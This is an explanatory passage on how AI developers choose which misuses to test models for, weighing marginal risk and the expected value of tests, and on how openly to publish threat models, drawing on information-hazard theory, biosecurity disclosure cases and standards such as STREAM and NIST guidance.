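Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that the research was not sufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. The studies covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why they seemed to contradict one another.

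The procedure can favour either catastrophic uses or common ones. Image generators let unskilled people make convincing sexual images of a particular person, so the added risk is large even though each case harms one victim. A model that only repeats published facts about a weapon might add very little risk. The fifth step often favours testing catastrophic uses, because banks can delay suspicious payments to limit fraud, while a country has few quick defences against a new disease.

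Zhang describes marginal risk as central to many later analyses but warns that people often struggle to agree on the baseline. In one of his examples, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical questions about dangerous biology before releasing its weights in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, but leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The measured increase in risk would therefore have been small compared with other downloadable models, but might have been large compared with a web search. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

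If every developer uses the latest rival model as its baseline, each can report a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with older tools, and that each of five successive models raises that figure by three percentage points. Each developer would report a three-point increase, but the success rate would have risen from 5% to 20%. OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids this by comparing models with tools from a fixed date, such as 2021.

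The same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but safeguards could still weaken considerably if several companies each relaxed theirs while staying only slightly safer than the last.

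### Putting numbers on the choice

A developer can compare two possible tests by estimating what each is worth:

value of a test = chance that the model enables the use × loss if it does × chance that the test changes the developer's decision

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* notes that evaluations inform the conditions of release and the design of safeguards, as well as the decision whether to release a model. A test of voice cloning, for example, might lead a developer to offer only approved voices. A test for a tracked category can lead a developer to pause work. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after assessing how dangerous Astra's hacking abilities might be.

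The numbers below are invented.

| | Rare catastrophe | Common fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model enables the use | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Loss | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Chance that the test changes the decision | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Value of the test | $30 million | $12.5 million |

The catastrophe test is worth more than twice as much, even though the catastrophe is 500 times less likely than the fraud. But if the chance of enabling the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the result changes:

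0.0001 × $100 billion × 0.3 = $3 million

The fraud test is now worth about four times as much. The two tests would be equally valuable if the chance of enabling the catastrophe were about 1 in 2,400.

Two people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe could therefore want different tests, even if they agree about every other number and about how much suffering matters. Experience won't settle their disagreement soon, because a long run of releases without a catastrophe is likely under either estimate.

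A developer who can't decide between the two probabilities should average them, which favours the catastrophe test. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 seem equally likely to be correct, the average is 0.00055, and the test is worth $16.5 million. The higher estimate accounts for most of that average, so the developer can act on it without being confident in it.

Supporters of a broader list can answer that the same reasoning would justify testing for almost any disaster. A far-fetched threat with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss would have an expected loss of $100 million. OpenAI's requirement for a causal path helps somewhat, because someone has to explain how the disaster would happen. But the explanation doesn't establish the probability, and a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is.

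### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of the tests. Suppose the catastrophe test is a $3 million uplift trial and the fraud test is a $250,000 listening experiment. With the original numbers, the trial returns $10 for every dollar spent and the experiment returns $50. Both are worth far more than they cost, so a developer with enough money should run both. The tests may not compete for staff either, since a fraud investigator could contribute little to laboratory work in biology.

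Repeated tests of the same use also become less valuable. If the developer has already run the catastrophe trial, a second one might have only a 0.1 chance of changing its decision. It would then be worth $10 million, less than the first fraud test. Even someone who accepts the case for a short list should eventually move on to common uses.

The fraud figure also depends on how the developer releases the model. On a hosted service, monitoring might stop the fraud after it had caused a tenth of the expected loss. A test before release could then prevent only the first $5 million of damage, and would be worth $1.25 million. For a model with downloadable weights, the full $50 million would remain at stake. Open-weight developers therefore have more reason than hosted services to test for common misuse before release.

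A changed decision also may not prevent the whole loss. Fraudsters blocked from one model, for example, may be able to commit the same fraud with another company's model. The developer should count only the part of the loss that its decision would prevent, which requires the estimate of marginal risk described earlier. It should also subtract the harm from false alarms, such as delaying a voice tool that people who have lost their speech could use.

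Distress is the hardest omission to fix. A formula in dollars, like the one in SaferAI's cyber study, barely counts it. Leaving distress out values it at zero, but any dollar value that analysts gave it would largely determine the result. A developer could instead reserve part of its testing budget for uses chosen by victims' groups and others at risk, so that testing for harms such as fake sexual images doesn't depend on financial loss.

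## How openly to discuss possible misuse

A developer that lets victims' groups choose some of its tests has to tell them something about the misuses it is already considering. The more people see a list of possible misuses, the more likely someone is to notice what is missing. But an attacker can also learn from a good list which harms are feasible and which steps are difficult.

### Ideas, details and attention

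Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. Three of his categories apply to lists of misuses:

- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Knowing that something is possible may be all that a capable person needs.
- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a weapon.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out a potent possibility, even if the idea and the data are already public.

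Attention hazards are the most awkward for people choosing tests. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the effective ones. With a list that ranks misuses by severity and feasibility, he can skip much of that search. Bostrom observes that the better defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

Hiding an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, and warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. AI developers have such an interest, because a company that calls its threat models too dangerous to publish also avoids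 criticism of them.

### Lessons from biology

Biologists have debated how openly to discuss misuse for longer than AI developers have. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that how open to be depends partly on who might use the information. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know about an easily discovered danger, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easily discovered danger may tell many of them something they could not have worked out alone.

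They also argue that the most hazardous information is the hardest to find. Threat modelling is meant to identify the hardest step in an attack, so its results can be more sensitive than the name of the harm.

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mouse virus they had altered killed vaccinated mice. The virus is related to smallpox, and some people thought the paper should never have been published. The Australian government favoured publication, largely because another team might otherwise create something dangerous without realising it. Some experts believed the paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think the reasons for disclosure have to be stronger in a case like this, because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

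The organisers of a threat-modelling workshop should agree who will see the results before anyone suggests a misuse. Secrecy imposed afterwards may come too late. In 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two teams not publish experiments that had made bird flu contagious between mammals, but one of the researchers had already described his work at a conference. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy also publicise the information and show attackers what experts fear.

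### One person is enough to publish

Even if nearly everyone judges a hazard correctly, one person who gets it wrong can publish it. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, discusses this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 100 researchers independently think of the same misuse, and that publishing it would be a mistake. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

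1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Lewis's example is a team that built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). The first two journals could not prevent publication, whether or not it was a mistake.

Researchers can reduce the risk by consulting others first. If each of the 100 researchers needed two colleagues to agree, and everyone's mistakes were independent, the chance of a wrong publication would fall to about 1 in 10,000. Colleagues often share assumptions, so the real improvement would be smaller. Giving all 100 a veto could block useful warnings. If each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly judging a useful warning too dangerous to publish, there would be a 63% chance that somebody blocked it.

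### The case for closed lists

People who work on the most serious harms tend to favour keeping lists of possible misuses private. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a flaw in the tools that screen synthetic DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard, and to leave any laboratory work to threat assessment professionals who can keep it classified. Demonstrating a danger may spread more hazardous knowledge than describing it in theory.

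Test results can be more sensitive than the list of misuses, because a result can confirm that a particular model is good at something the list only names as a possible use. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* warns that revealing a little-known way around a model's safeguards could speed up misuse, and recommends strict control over who has access.

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes how two companies arranged closed testing. In 2023, Anthropic worked with experts to define threat models, the barriers to each harm, and tasks that would show whether a model could overcome them. Leading biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's model through a purpose-built secure interface. Microsoft gave a small group of national security specialists early access to GPT-4 and interviewed them about the risks.

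Closed arrangements also let people contribute knowledge they could not publish. NIST notes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and suggests that developers may need to share sensitive documentation only with national security authorities. Nondisclosure agreements keep what outside testers learn confidential, but they make the testers somewhat less independent.

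### The case for open lists

The same NIST draft recommends that developers share their threat profiles with other companies and the public, except for classified or highly sensitive details. NIST reasons that shared profiles would save everyone work. A small developer with no biologist on staff could start from a larger company's analysis instead of guessing.

Disclosure also lets outsiders check the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that readers who know which threat models a developer used can judge whether the tests suit those models and identify important gaps in the risks covered. Published results also give other people time to prepare defences, which matters most when a release is irreversible.

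Advocates of openness also distrust companies that evaluate their own products. STREAM cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders, and that they therefore naturally see publication as dangerous.

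### How partial disclosure works

Most practical proposals fall between these positions. The simplest is to publish the risk domain and withhold the scenario. OpenAI's paper suggests that a developer might disclose the categories it tested, the testers' backgrounds and a few examples that influenced its decisions. An outsider could then see whether the developer had tested for fraud, but not whether those tests included live calls in a cloned voice.

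Under tiered access, the public might see the domains, vetted researchers the threat models, and officials with security clearance the most sensitive bottlenecks. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who receives hazardous information. Vetting takes time, though, and may exclude the people with unusual backgrounds who are most likely to notice an omission.

A trusted third party can check details that are withheld from the public. Under STREAM, a developer may leave hazardous details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer then includes that body's statement about what it saw in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes, so the main change would be telling readers what the institutes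 concluded.

STREAM's 28 criteria also set out how much a public report should reveal. A report must identify the type of actor, the misuse vector (such as a known pathogen or a new one) and the capability of concern. For full marks, it must also explain why the test is a suitable measure. In STREAM's sample answer, the actors are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, and the developer assumes that laboratory technique is their main barrier. A reader could dispute that assumption without learning any techniques from the answer.

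The standard also calls for a sample question from each test, but developers may black out the dangerous parts. One example answer hides the pathogen and the method but reveals that the question is of about average difficulty.

However, none of the 28 criteria covers how the developer chose its threat models or which ones it rejected. A report could get full marks even if the developer had overlooked a serious misuse. The selection record that NIST's voluntary draft recommends would help to fill this gap.

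Developers' public documents often disclose less than either text recommends. STREAM found in 2025 that model reports, also called system cards, frequently omitted basic details of how companies ran their tests. Many of the safety policies Zhang compared were also vague about attackers, so readers can't judge how those companies chose their threat models.

Third parties could help identify omissions by writing their own lists of misuses before seeing the developer's. The developer could then publish how much the lists overlapped without publishing the entries. For example, it might report that reviewers proposed 40 misuses, that 31 were already on its list, and that it added six of the other nine. This would give readers some evidence of how complete the list is while revealing almost nothing to attackers.

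### Whether warnings gave al-Qaeda the idea

The best-known evidence that warnings can inspire attackers comes from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed it came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message on it that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, sent to Atif in April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to produce.

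The two men started a weapons programme the following month. The article suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax could devastate a city.

Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie, so the message is strong evidence that public warnings drew his attention to these weapons. It is weaker evidence that he would otherwise have ignored them. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition and notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. These accounts are compatible, because a group that already wanted such weapons could still learn from its enemies which kind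 to try. Lewis and colleagues write that American concern prompted the programme, but the message doesn't justify that strong a claim.

The warnings did not give al-Qaeda the ability to make a weapon. Its programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the invasion began. Still, a US commission concluded in 2005 that the work was further along than intelligence agencies had first estimated. An AI model that could supply some of the missing expertise might make a similar warning more dangerous today.

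This history gives more reason to avoid advertising how easy an attack would be than to avoid naming a risk domain. Governments and companies already name biological weapons in public, so another mention adds little.

### Whether secrecy hides mistakes

In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of teams that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

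Secrecy had therefore made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated. This case is good evidence that withholding data can delay the correction of a mistake, though the mistake was one wrong finding, not a harm missing from a list. The case also supports tiered access, because the other laboratories found the problem after receiving samples that were not publicly available.

The Volkswagen and Merck cases are less relevant because both companies knew about the bad results they were hiding, whereas a developer with an incomplete list may not know that anything is missing. The drug researchers are a closer match because they overlooked how their own model could be misused until outsiders prompted them, although they had not been keeping a list secret.

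None of these cases shows that secrecy concealed a gap in an AI developer's list of misuses. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't find gaps in a list they have never seen.

### Deciding entry by entry

The evidence on both sides concerns particular pieces of information, so a developer has little reason to apply one rule to its whole list. For a severe weapons risk, it could divide the material like this:

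| Material | Main hazard | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Idea, usually slight if governments already name it | Everyone |
| Type of actor and general capability | Attention | Everyone, without claims about how easy the attack is |
| The step that stops most attackers | Attention, possibly severe | Vetted specialists and a third party |
| Test questions, answers and methods | Data | The testers and a third party, with a redacted example for the public |

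Voice-cloning fraud needs much less secrecy, because fraudsters already know the method and families and banks need to know what to look for. But if testers find a new way to fool a particular bank's security checks, the developer should tell the bank first and publish the details only after the bank has fixed the problem.
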